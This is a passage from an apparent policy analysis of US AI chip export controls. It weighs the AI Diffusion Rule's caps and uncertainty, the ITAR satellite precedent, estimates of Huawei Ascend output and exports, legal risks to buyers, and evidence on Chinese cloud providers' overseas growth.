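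Replacing old chips might also have used up a country's quota. BIS described the country cap as a limit on installed computing power but planned to measure it by adding up the licenses it had granted since 2025. Under the rule, broken or resold chips did not count toward the ceilings for companies with national status. The passage on country caps has no similar exception, so Glueck had reason to ask whether upgrades would count.

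Governments could double their country's chip cap by signing an agreement with the United States. According to the White House fact sheet, these agreements would align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. A government that does a lot of business with China might have decided that the extra chips were not worth these terms.

### Uncertainty about future rules

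The AI Diffusion Rule's three-year schedule, which BIS presented as a way to give industry predictability, did not specify limits after 2027. A company deciding in 2025 whether to build a data center needed to know what the later limits would be. Microsoft's complaint that customers doubted future supply stemmed from this gap.

The government then made planning harder by announcing in May 2025 that it would end the rule but leaving it in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. The rule had also codified or reinforced some earlier BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear whether those parts still applied.

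In May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance confirming its older license requirement for Chinese-owned companies. The guidance also let "bona fide" data center operators keep using the chips they had, but only "until further notice". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the guidance did not define a bona fide operator or give a timeline.

Under the November 2026 rule, BIS can add countries to the five that now need licenses. BIS also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls. Data centers already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind. An operator therefore has to worry about both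 future orders and contracts it believed were legal when it signed them.

Uncertainty affects renters more than the other terms do, because moving a large system to a cloud provider commits them for years. It is also the hardest term to measure. Microsoft described worried customers but did not say how many there were or whether any left. Some may have gained by waiting. A developer in the Gulf who put off a decision in January 2025 saw Washington drop the caps four months later.

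### What happened with satellites

The best-studied case of customers avoiding US export rules comes from the space industry. In the 1990s, US companies sent commercial satellites to China for launch on cheap Chinese rockets. One of these rockets crashed in 1996 with a satellite built by the US company Loral, and Loral engineers helped investigate. Congress feared that such help had improved China's missiles, so it moved the licensing of commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department to the State Department, effective March 1999. The State Department regulated them as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

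Under these rules, a French satellite containing a single controlled American component needed US permission to be sent abroad, and permission for a launch in China became practically impossible to get. The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing a satellite that it said contained no ITAR-controlled parts. It sold about half a dozen of these "ITAR-free" satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. Several of the buyers were Chinese, but Indonesia's Indosat and the European operator Eutelsat each bought one. Thales Alenia Space dropped the product in 2013, after the US government found that some American parts in it were controlled after all.

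These sales show that customers will go to some trouble to avoid a US rule, and that a supplier will redesign its product for them. They also suggest that terms that prohibit something matter more than terms that add paperwork. Eutelsat and Indosat could have tolerated more paperwork, but they could not get a Chinese launch for a US-controlled satellite.

The US share of world satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005, according to the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that campaigned to loosen the rules. But the licensing change came in 1999, so it can't explain any decline before then. The telecoms crash after 2000 also cut orders for new satellites, and with only a few dozen large orders a year, a handful of contracts can change the shares considerably. European manufacturers were becoming stronger anyway, and a weak euro made their prices more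 attractive for several years.

In a survey by BIS and the Air Force Research Laboratory, published in 2007, US space companies reported spending about $50 million a year on complying with export controls and losing about $600 million a year in foreign sales because of them. These are the companies' own estimates, and a company may blame export controls for a contract it lost on price. But even if the companies overstated their lost sales by a factor of three, the losses would still have been four times the cost of compliance. For AI chips too, counting only the hours spent on paperwork could miss most of the harm.

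A law signed in January 2013 allowed the president to relax the satellite rules, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control the following year. By then, American manufacturers had spent 15 years under the stricter rules, competing against European companies that could already build satellites of similar quality in 1999. Huawei, by contrast, had no chip to match Nvidia's best when the AI Diffusion Rule came out.

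## Whether Chinese suppliers have enough AI chips to sell abroad

When a US rule stops an American company from supplying a customer, a rival may supply that customer instead, which is called backfill. Chinese companies can backfill AI chips only if they make enough of them, if the chips are good enough for the customer's purpose, and if they are willing to send chips abroad while buyers in China don't have enough. They may meet these conditions for a ministry that wants a few hundred chips to run a chatbot, but not for a developer that wants 100,000.

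Most of the evidence is about Huawei, which accounts for roughly 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce. Including the other Chinese chipmakers would raise the totals below by about a quarter.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 AI chip production from its memory supply. AI chips need memory that can feed data to the processor quickly. The best kind is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Two South Korean companies and an American one dominate the market for advanced HBM, and in December 2024 the US tightened its controls on HBM sales to China. Epoch AI calculated how many chips Huawei could build with the memory from each of its sources, then converted those numbers into H100-equivalents.

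In this table, the last column applies Epoch AI's conversion method to each row:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
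| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips over the same year, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, but they would provide less than 4 percent as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that figure reaches only 6 percent.

Some rows are much more certain than others. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative because it is based on unusual jumps in two memory distributors' revenue. But that row is small, and the total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The 910C row matters more for the future because it makes up almost 40 percent of the computing power, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile behind it to run out this year.

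*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar result with a simpler method. It multiplied public estimates of how many chips Huawei could make by the chip performance on Huawei's published roadmap. One million chips in 2026 would give Huawei under 3 percent of Nvidia's computing power, and two million would give it about 4 percent. McGuire was arguing against selling better Nvidia chips to China, and a weak Huawei helps that case, but the more generous assumption of two million chips gives almost the same result as Epoch AI's estimate.

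The chip research firm SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about Huawei's supply of processors. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) thought that Chinese factories could make enough processors for over five million 910Cs in 2026, but that Huawei would not have the memory to finish them. They thought Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM. They noted that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on the machines that print advanced chips.

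Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 unless it got more foreign memory. Instead, output seems to have nearly doubled from 800,000 chips in 2025, partly because Huawei designed its 950PR chip to work with slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered that memory unsuitable for running AI models at scale, but by June 2026 Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were buying the chip. The US government's estimate was further off, putting China's entire 2025 production at 200,000 AI chips. This record gives some support to people who expect Huawei to find a way around its next shortage.

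Huawei would still need a very large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Using only Chinese HBM, it would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

Huawei could supply a customer in Kenya without matching Nvidia's output, as long as it had some chips left over, so Nvidia's output is not the best yardstick for backfill. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be far fewer than Nvidia, but 14 to 20 times what Huawei makes now, which could change the argument about backfill considerably.

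### What a country's order would take

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the ordinary cap for a Tier Two country was about 50,000 H100s. Suppose that a country wanted that much computing power from Huawei in 2026:

50,000 ÷ 880,000 = 5.7 percent of Huawei's output for the year

Ten such countries would take 57 percent. The same ten orders would take about 2 percent of Nvidia's output.

Those figures apply only if every country orders in the same year. If the ten countries instead spread their purchases evenly over the three years the cap covered, they would need chips equal to about 19 percent of Huawei's 2026 output each year. Huawei might be able to supply that many, but they would be a noticeable share of its production.

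The type of chip also makes a big difference. An Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so it takes about 99,000 of them to supply 50,000 H100-equivalents. A country that insisted on the 950DT, the version with fast memory, would need 31 percent of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects in 2026. Three such countries would need nearly all of them.

A single data center with the equivalent of 200,000 H100s would need 23 percent of Huawei's AI chip output for the year. Caps most restrict developers of that size, and Huawei is least able to supply them. Huawei could easily supply customers who want a few thousand chips or fewer, but most of them would have stayed below the AI Diffusion Rule's limits anyway.

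### Whether the chips are good enough

On paper, Nvidia's B300 does almost seven times as much arithmetic per second as Huawei's Ascend 950. The older 910C is closer to Nvidia's H100 in theory, but DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found that it delivered only 60 percent of the H100's performance in practice, according to McGuire. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by wiring more of them together. Its current system links 384 chips, and a new one is meant to link 8,192. The larger system's performance depends on the job, because data moving between distant chips passes through shared connections that can get congested.

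Training a new model is the hardest task for Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek tried to train one on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but it never completed a training run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is part of the problem, and customers may also have to adapt programs they wrote for Nvidia chips to work with it.

Running a finished model is easier than training one, and it is what most cloud customers need. The chip first processes the user's question, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer piece by piece, reading the model's weights from memory again for each piece. In this second stage, memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can move in and out of memory each second, often matters more than arithmetic speed.

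Huawei looks better by this measure. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. The 950DT has half the bandwidth at half the price, so the two are level:

4,000 GB per second ÷ $20,000 = 0.2 GB per second per dollar

8,000 GB per second ÷ $40,000 = 0.2 GB per second per dollar

The actual price turned out to be much higher. In September 2026, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or $37,255, for a 950DT card, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). That cuts the bandwidth per dollar to about 0.11, roughly half of what Epoch AI assumed. Reuters also gives prices for Huawei's other chips, which make it possible to extend the comparison:

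| Chip | Price | Bandwidth, GB per second | GB per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $40,000 (assumed) | 8,000 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT | $37,300 | 4,000 | 0.11 |
| Ascend 950PR | $11,900 | 1,600 | 0.13 |
| Ascend 910C | $16,400 | 3,200 | 0.20 |

The 910C is still about level with Nvidia on price, but it depends on the shrinking stockpile of foreign memory. These prices are from unnamed sources and apply inside China. Huawei or the Chinese government could offer foreign buyers a discount to win a contract. Electricity and software would add to the cost of Ascend chips, because each chip does less work and a buyer needs more of them.

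Good value per chip doesn't increase the number of chips Huawei can supply. All 1.5 million Ascends equal under 4 percent of Nvidia's output when measured by arithmetic performance, and only 5 to 6 percent when measured by memory bandwidth. But chip quality probably doesn't rule Huawei out for a foreign government that wants to run an existing model on a few hundred chips. DeepSeek already runs its latest models on the Ascend 950 series, and the government could run the same open-weight models on the same hardware.

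### Whether Huawei would send them abroad

Every chip Huawei exports leaves one fewer for Chinese customers. DeepSeek alone plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, although delivery may run into 2027.

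Prices also point to a shortage. Reuters' sources said the 950DT's price had risen 20 to 50 percent in two months, while The Straits Times puts the increase at 60 percent. Memory is scarce enough that Chinese chipmakers buy it on the grey market for several times what buyers elsewhere pay. A smaller chipmaker, Iluvatar CoreX, gave ByteDance chips it had set aside for its own use.

McGuire concluded that China was very unlikely to spare scarce chips for data centers overseas. This is persuasive for large orders, but Huawei may have reasons to fill small foreign orders even when it could sell the chips at home. It is leading a Beijing-backed campaign to sell the Chinese AI stack abroad. Huawei would give up little by exporting a few thousand chips, and a working data center in another country would be useful for marketing.

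US policy toward China affects how many chips Chinese suppliers can export. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip slightly better than the H100, to Chinese customers. McGuire warned that large sales could free Chinese-made chips for export. Cutting off Chinese companies' remote access to US chips abroad would instead make Huawei less able to supply customers abroad in the short run. If Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s abroad, as IAPS's sources suggest they could, replacing that capacity would take about three quarters of Huawei's 2026 output. But the extra demand could also give Huawei more money and more reason to expand.

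### Offers and deliveries

By late August 2026, Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell its Ascend AI chips abroad without a confirmed export, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. In 2025 it approached buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia with only a couple of thousand chips, and offered its second-best model because it could not make enough of the more advanced 910C.

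Huawei's 2026 offer to Egypt included better chips. The company proposed 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training and another 600 chips, either the same type or the older 910B, for running models. It promised to finish the work in 12 months. The whole order would be about 1,000 H100-equivalents at most, or little more than 0.1 percent of Huawei's output for the year.

That is also less than the 1,700 H100-equivalents that each buyer could have imported without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would therefore hardly have restricted an order the size of the best-documented Chinese offer of 2026. Huawei may have been competing on price, speed or politics, but it was not supplying computing power that such a cap would have kept the buyer from importing.

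In September, Egypt announced a $1 billion data center with Nvidia technology (Lee 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). It is not clear whether this settled the tender Huawei had bid on. The new center is designed for 200 megawatts, while 2,008 Ascend chips would draw about 1.5 megawatts if each used as much power as a 910C.

Malaysia could become a more important customer. In September 2026, it was leaning toward Huawei chips for a $494 million government AI project (Bloomberg, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). That would make it the first foreign government known to choose Chinese AI chips over American ones (Telecompaper, *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*). But as of September 8, Malaysia had not announced a supplier, and the number of chips was unclear (Wang, *Malaysia weighs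 Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, 2026).

If Malaysia spent half of the money on 910Cs at the Chinese price, it would get about 15,000 chips, or 12,000 H100-equivalents. That is around 1.4 percent of Huawei's 2026 output, so Huawei could supply the project if it wanted to. The order would be much larger than the one in Egypt, but only about a quarter of the AI Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap for a country.

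Customers can also rent Ascend chips without importing them. Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 computing service to overseas customers on November 30, 2026, two months after launching it in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The launch is the strongest evidence so far that Huawei is ready to share its newest chips with foreign customers. In June, the head of its Latin American cloud business had said only that the company was considering deploying Ascend chips in the region, and described the Ascend 950 family as "still in the early stages" of deployment in China, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026).

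The launch does not show that the service has customers or spare capacity for them. TechNode names no users and does not give the number of chips or their location. If the chips are in China, a startup in Jakarta could rent them over the internet, but a hospital that has to keep patient data in Indonesia could not. The launch also followed a timetable that Huawei Cloud had announced in September, so the November US restrictions did not prompt it.

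### Legal risks for the buyer

A customer that finds a willing Chinese supplier still has to consider US law. On May 13, 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on Chinese AI chips. Its press release first said that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS soon replaced this with a warning to companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend chips.

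Under the guidance, liability depends on how the chip was made and what the user knew, although the original sentence suggested that every user was breaking the law. The guidance relies on General Prohibition 10, an export regulation that forbids people to buy, sell, transport, service or use an item if they know that someone broke the rules in making or supplying it. BIS reasoned that Chinese companies probably used US technology or equipment to design or produce these chips, and probably did so without the necessary license. It named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, which made it harder for buyers to claim not to have known. Penalties can include fines, prison and loss of access to US goods.

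There is fairly strong evidence that Huawei obtained silicon for its 910C AI chip in violation of US controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC supplied Huawei with more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for the 910B and 910C. Each 910C contains two dies. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that Malaysia was considering the 910C.

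The Ascend 950 was not on the list, but the guidance could still apply to it. The guidance covers Chinese chips powerful enough to need a US license, and the main threshold for AI chips is a TPP of 4,800. A 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 8,000.

Buying Ascends now is riskiest for companies that need American suppliers, such as a data center operator that hopes to buy Nvidia chips next year. A government with few plans to buy American chips may decide that Washington is unlikely to punish it. Buyers who do business in China also have to consider China's commerce ministry, which warned that people who help carry out the US guidance could be breaking Chinese law.

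The guidance complicates the argument that strict US terms send customers to China, because the US government not only limits the supply of American chips but also threatens people who buy Chinese ones. If the threat works, some customers will wait or go without instead of switching.

China may add its own conditions on AI exports. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover restricted models that a Chinese company installs overseas, but not models that foreigners use through a website, an app or an API. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

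The draft Chinese export rules would change little for a bank in Nairobi that uses a Chinese chatbot over the internet, but a ministry that wants Huawei to build a cluster in its own country and install a Chinese model there might have to wait for Beijing's approval. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters already have to register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Customers who leave US suppliers to avoid export licensing could therefore face it again in China, although the rules are not final and may turn out to be light.

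### Chinese clouds that run on American chips

Chinese cloud companies don't have to use Chinese chips. For years they could rent the Nvidia chips they were not allowed to buy, from suppliers such as a Malaysian data center company, and use them to train their own models or sell AI services to customers in the region.

It is hard to say how much of the Chinese clouds' AI business abroad works this way, because data center operators rarely name their tenants and the subject has become sensitive. In November 2026, Malaysia's YTL denied a media report that its data center unit had helped give Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips (Tanner, *YTL denies report that its data centre gave China access*).

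The indirect evidence suggests that Chinese companies depend heavily on American hardware. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data center outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. US cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, mainly because the Chinese companies could not get enough chips. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western chips. DeepSeek has since moved more of this work to Huawei chips, but leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia for training.

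This gives Washington some control over what Chinese clouds can sell. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for them to rent Nvidia chips abroad, and they would need Huawei's Ascend chips to replace what they lose. The restrictions may also leave local customers short of chips. Nvidia reportedly told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop sending servers that contain its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (Tanner, *Nvidia's manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA*). If the halt lasts, Huawei will have a gap to fill in four countries while it can't meet demand in China.

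The shortage matters much less for ordinary cloud services. A retailer storing sales records or running a website needs standard processors and disks, not the latest AI chips. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud can expand that business with few or no Ascend chips.

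## How far Chinese clouds have expanded abroad, and whether US rules explain it

Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent all sell more cloud services abroad than they did a few years ago. But their growth began before the AI Diffusion Rule, and US providers have grown quickly too. How big the Chinese expansion looks depends on whether one counts regions, capacity, revenue or customers. The companies disclose the most about their regions, but the number of regions is the weakest guide to how much business they do.

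### Four ways to count

A cloud region is a location where a provider runs data centers, grouped into separately powered availability zones. Providers announce regions before opening them, and some never open. *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (S&P Global, 2026) reports that Google dropped Uruguay and five other countries from its list of planned regions. Providers can also open new regions in existing data centers. ByteDance's cloud business plans to open its first Middle Eastern region in data centers that a Saudi telecoms company already runs, according to *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

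Working capacity, in megawatts or chips, would be a better measure, but providers rarely publish it by country. It can also mislead, because if Alibaba rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia to train its own Qwen models, its capacity there would grow even if it gained no Malaysian customers.

A company's total cloud revenue may include sales to other parts of the company. Huawei's cloud business had revenue of 72.1 billion yuan in 2025, but only 32.2 billion of that came from outside Huawei, according to its annual report, *2025 年年度报告*. News coverage sometimes uses totals that include internal sales. For example, RCR Wireless' *Huawei Cloud expands global footprint* gives 68.8 billion yuan for 2024, about twice what outside customers paid.

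The number of local customers comes closest to measuring whether US rules push customers toward Chinese providers. A Chinese game studio that already uses Tencent Cloud at home may use it in Jakarta too, and might never have considered Amazon. Its spending counts as overseas growth, but no customer has left a US provider. Company announcements often don't clearly separate local customers from those that come from China. Alibaba Cloud (2026) includes Panasonic Digital (Shanghai) and Unity China among the "global enterprises" it works with. The same list includes two local customers, an Indonesian delivery company and a Malaysian entertainment company.

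Even a count of local customers would include companies that had never used a US cloud and had no plans to. None of the three providers publishes how many customers chose it over an American offer, which would settle the question.

### Regions and plans

Alibaba Cloud had 92 availability zones at the end of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Alibaba Cloud continues to surge in Q3* (2026), and 107 by September 2026. Tencent Cloud had 58 zones around the start of 2025, according to EqualOcean's *Computing power is productivity*. It had 64 in November 2025, according to Tencent Cloud, and 66 by August 2026, when Tencent Cloud (2026) announced its first region in Malaysia. Huawei Cloud had the same number of zones at the end of 2025 as in Fierce Network's *China's cloud and AI giants build a parallel tech universe*, an industry article from earlier that year.

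| Provider | Earlier in 2025 | Late 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 89 zones, 29 regions | 92 zones, 29 regions | 107 zones, 31 regions |
| Huawei Cloud | 101 zones, 34 regions | 101 zones, 34 regions | – |
| Tencent Cloud | 58 zones, 21 regions | 64 zones, 22 regions | 66 zones, 23 regions |

These totals include China, where Alibaba had about half of its regions in 2025. China also skews counts for Asia as a whole. *Asia's Cloud Infrastructure Boom* (Christian, 2026), from the research firm TeleGeography, puts more than 150 of Asia's roughly 300 availability zones in China, followed by Japan with 32.

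Region counts also make the Chinese companies look closer to their US rivals than they are. Fierce Network counted 38 regions for Amazon in 2025, four more than Huawei. But the market research firm Gartner (2025) put Amazon's 2024 infrastructure revenue at $64.8 billion, about nine times Huawei's $7.1 billion.

In September 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would open its first regions in Türkiye, Finland and the Netherlands within 12 months. It also plans to expand its data centers in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, France and Hong Kong. It wants more than 20 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032 (Woollacott, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud eyes European gains in global infrastructure build-out*). Ma cites a Citigroup estimate that this capacity could support about $160 billion a year in revenue from outside customers.

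The 20-gigawatt target covers the whole world, including China, and Alibaba has not said how much will be abroad. It also depends on chips that don't exist yet. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. If each drew 750 watts, like the 910C, they would use about 1.1 gigawatts. Alibaba also designs its own chips, and much of its capacity will go to ordinary servers and cooling, but filling 20 gigawatts with Chinese AI hardware would still take a very large increase in production.

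### Overseas revenue

Overseas cloud revenue is hard to measure because Chinese cloud companies mostly report growth rates rather than amounts. Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 53 percent in the quarter to September 2026, and revenue from customers outside the company rose 64 percent, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*. Alibaba attributed the growth largely to demand for AI products. Both figures combine revenue from China and abroad.

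Huawei's cloud revenue from external customers fell 3.5 percent in 2025, to about $4.6 billion, according to TrendForce. Yet Huawei says its cloud business grew in Asia-Pacific and grew fast in the Americas. It says only that the business met expectations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The fall therefore probably came from China, and Huawei's foreign cloud sales may have risen. In 2024, its public cloud revenue outside China grew by more than 50 percent, according to Fierce Network.

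Tencent Cloud doubled its number of overseas customers in 2025, and its international business had "double-digit growth", according to Wang (2026), in *Tencent Cloud mulls AI-related growth*. Double-digit growth is less than 100 percent, so revenue grew more slowly than the number of customers. The average customer therefore spent less, probably because many of the new customers were small.

According to an industry projection on Tencent Cloud's website, the overseas share of Chinese cloud companies' revenue will rise from under 10 percent in 2026 to over 30 percent in 2030. The forecast may be optimistic, since Tencent sells cloud services. If the starting share of under 10 percent applies to Alibaba, less than $1.7 billion of its roughly $17 billion in infrastructure revenue came from abroad in 2025, which would be under 0.8 percent of the world market.

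### Market shares

Alibaba's share of the world market for infrastructure services rose to 7.7 percent in 2025, from 7.2 percent in 2024, according to Gartner figures reported by TechNode Global. This only brought it back to where it had been in 2022. Gartner (2021) and Gartner (2024) give figures for earlier years, in percent:

| Provider | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 40.8 | 39.9 | 39.0 | 37.7 |
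| Microsoft | 19.7 | 21.5 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| Google | 6.1 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Alibaba | 9.5 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Huawei | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |

Between 2020 and 2024, the combined market share of the three US leaders rose from 66.6 to 70.6 percent, while that of Alibaba and Huawei fell from 13.7 to 11.3 percent. Amazon lost share, but Microsoft and Google gained more than it lost.

More recent figures for the US companies use a wider definition of the market, which includes platforms for building software. On that basis, Amazon had 28 percent in mid-2026, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 15 percent, for a total of 63 percent, according to Petri's *Generative AI Fuels Cloud Market Growth as Revenue Reaches $143 Billion*. Fierce Network quotes Synergy Research Group figures for July 2025 with the same total for the three US companies, and with Alibaba at 4 percent and Huawei at 2 percent.

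Alibaba looks much stronger in Asia-Pacific, where Gartner gives it 22.5 percent of the market in 2025, up from 20.8 percent. But that figure includes China, as a calculation with the market sizes in China Innovation Watch's *Alibaba Cloud's China IaaS share hits 32.8% on AI demand* (2026) makes clear:

Asia-Pacific: 22.5 percent × $75.2 billion = $16.9 billion

World: 7.7 percent × $222.2 billion = $17.1 billion

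Gartner's Asia-Pacific region appears to include China, since otherwise Alibaba would have earned almost nothing at home, where it is the largest provider. Allowing for rounding, the two results also leave at most about $0.3 billion for Europe, Africa, the Middle East and the Americas combined. Huawei's annual report counts China separately from Asia-Pacific, so the two companies' regional figures can't be compared directly.

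China Innovation Watch reports that Alibaba grew 34.4 percent in China and roughly 35 percent worldwide, so most of the gain in its world share came from its home market. Foreign sales are such a small part of the total that they could have grown much faster without noticeably changing the worldwide growth rate. But Alibaba's revenue in Singapore at least doubled, and TechNode Global ranks it second in Malaysia and Indonesia, so it has a substantial business in parts of Southeast Asia.

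Market shares are also weak evidence about chip rules because infrastructure designed for AI made up just under 10 percent of the market in 2025 ($21.5 billion of $222.2 billion), according to Gartner (2026). The rest was mostly ordinary computing and storage, which the AI Diffusion Rule didn't restrict. A few large AI customers could therefore have moved to Chinese providers without changing these shares much. The figures probably also miss customers who use Qwen through an API, since the API is a service built on top of the infrastructure.

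### Whether the growth followed the rule

If the AI Diffusion Rule sent customers to Chinese clouds, those clouds should have grown faster after January 2025. Their growth might have slowed after May 2025, when the Trump administration dropped the rule.

The growth began much earlier. Huawei Cloud says its Asia-Pacific revenue grew by more than 40 percent a year over the five years to January 2026, which means it more than quintupled. Tencent (2025) reports high double-digit growth abroad over three years. These are the companies' own claims, and Huawei's average doesn't show whether growth jumped in 2025. But Huawei had already grown by more than 50 percent outside China in 2024, before the rule.

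Growth also showed no consistent slowdown after May 2025. Alibaba added 15 zones in the first nine months of 2026, up from three in the last part of 2025. Its cloud revenue grew 26 percent in the second quarter of 2025, 36 percent in the fourth, and 53 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Tencent added six zones between early 2025 and November, but only two in the following nine months. Huawei added none in the second half of 2025.

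New zones and regions can take years to open, so the lack of a jump in early 2025 is weak evidence about the rule's effect. Microsoft has been working on a region in Taiwan since 2020, and S&P Global expects it to open this year. If a Chinese provider had decided to build a region in Malaysia because of the rule, it might still not be open. Spending plans can change faster. In February 2025, a month after the rule came out, Alibaba announced that it would invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. But Alibaba probably began preparing a plan of that size before January, and the total includes spending in China.

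Customers may also have acted on fear of future rules, particularly as the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations until November 2026. Growth after May 2025 is therefore compatible with the opponents' argument, and so is growth before January 2025, because customers already knew about the chip controls of 2022 and 2023. But if growth at any time fits the argument, the timing of growth can't be evidence for or against it.

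S&P Global found that five US cloud companies and Alibaba opened 15 cloud regions in 2025, up from eight in 2024. Alibaba opened one of the 15, in Mexico. The US companies opened regions in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Mexico and Chile, all Tier Two countries. S&P Global thinks the companies had planned most of these regions before the AI boom, so the openings show little about how customers reacted to the rule. They do show that US providers kept building in countries where the rule's opponents expected them to lose market share.

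US providers' revenue also grew quickly. Google Cloud's rose 82 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $24.8 billion, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. It grew faster than Alibaba did in the following quarter, and from a much larger base. Gartner estimates that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure services rose 180 percent in 2025. An industry-wide boom, rather than US rules, explains most of the Chinese growth, although it could hide US losses in particular countries.

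### Whether they expanded where the rule was strictest

Another test is to compare places. If the caps sent customers to Chinese clouds, those clouds should have gained more in Tier Two countries than in Tier One. Alibaba's September 2026 plans cover both groups:

| Tier under the rule | First region | More data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Tier One | Finland, Netherlands | Germany, France |
| Tier Two | Türkiye | Malaysia, United Arab Emirates |
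| Tier Three | – | Hong Kong |

The caps didn't apply to Finland, so they can't explain why Alibaba is going there. Since Alibaba expects to find customers there anyway, it may well have expected to find them in Türkiye even without the caps.

Tencent has also expanded in countries from different tiers. According to Tencent Cloud, it opened a third zone in Frankfurt in March 2026, and its other recent additions include Osaka and Riyadh. Germany and Japan were in Tier One, and Saudi Arabia was in Tier Two.

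Huawei fits the opponents' prediction better. Its regions are mainly in Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, with few in Europe and none in the United States. But it opened nearly all of them before the rule could have had any effect, and Western governments had spent years restricting its telecoms equipment over security concerns. Huawei would probably have looked for customers in Tier Two countries regardless of the rule.

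A list of countries doesn't show how much each provider builds. Alibaba may be planning a small site in Finland and a huge one in Malaysia, but the list would count them equally. A better test would compare the growth of Chinese providers' capacity in each tier before and after January 2025, but the companies don't publish the necessary figures. Fear of future rules could also matter, since a Malaysian customer had more reason than a Finnish one to expect new limits on chips.

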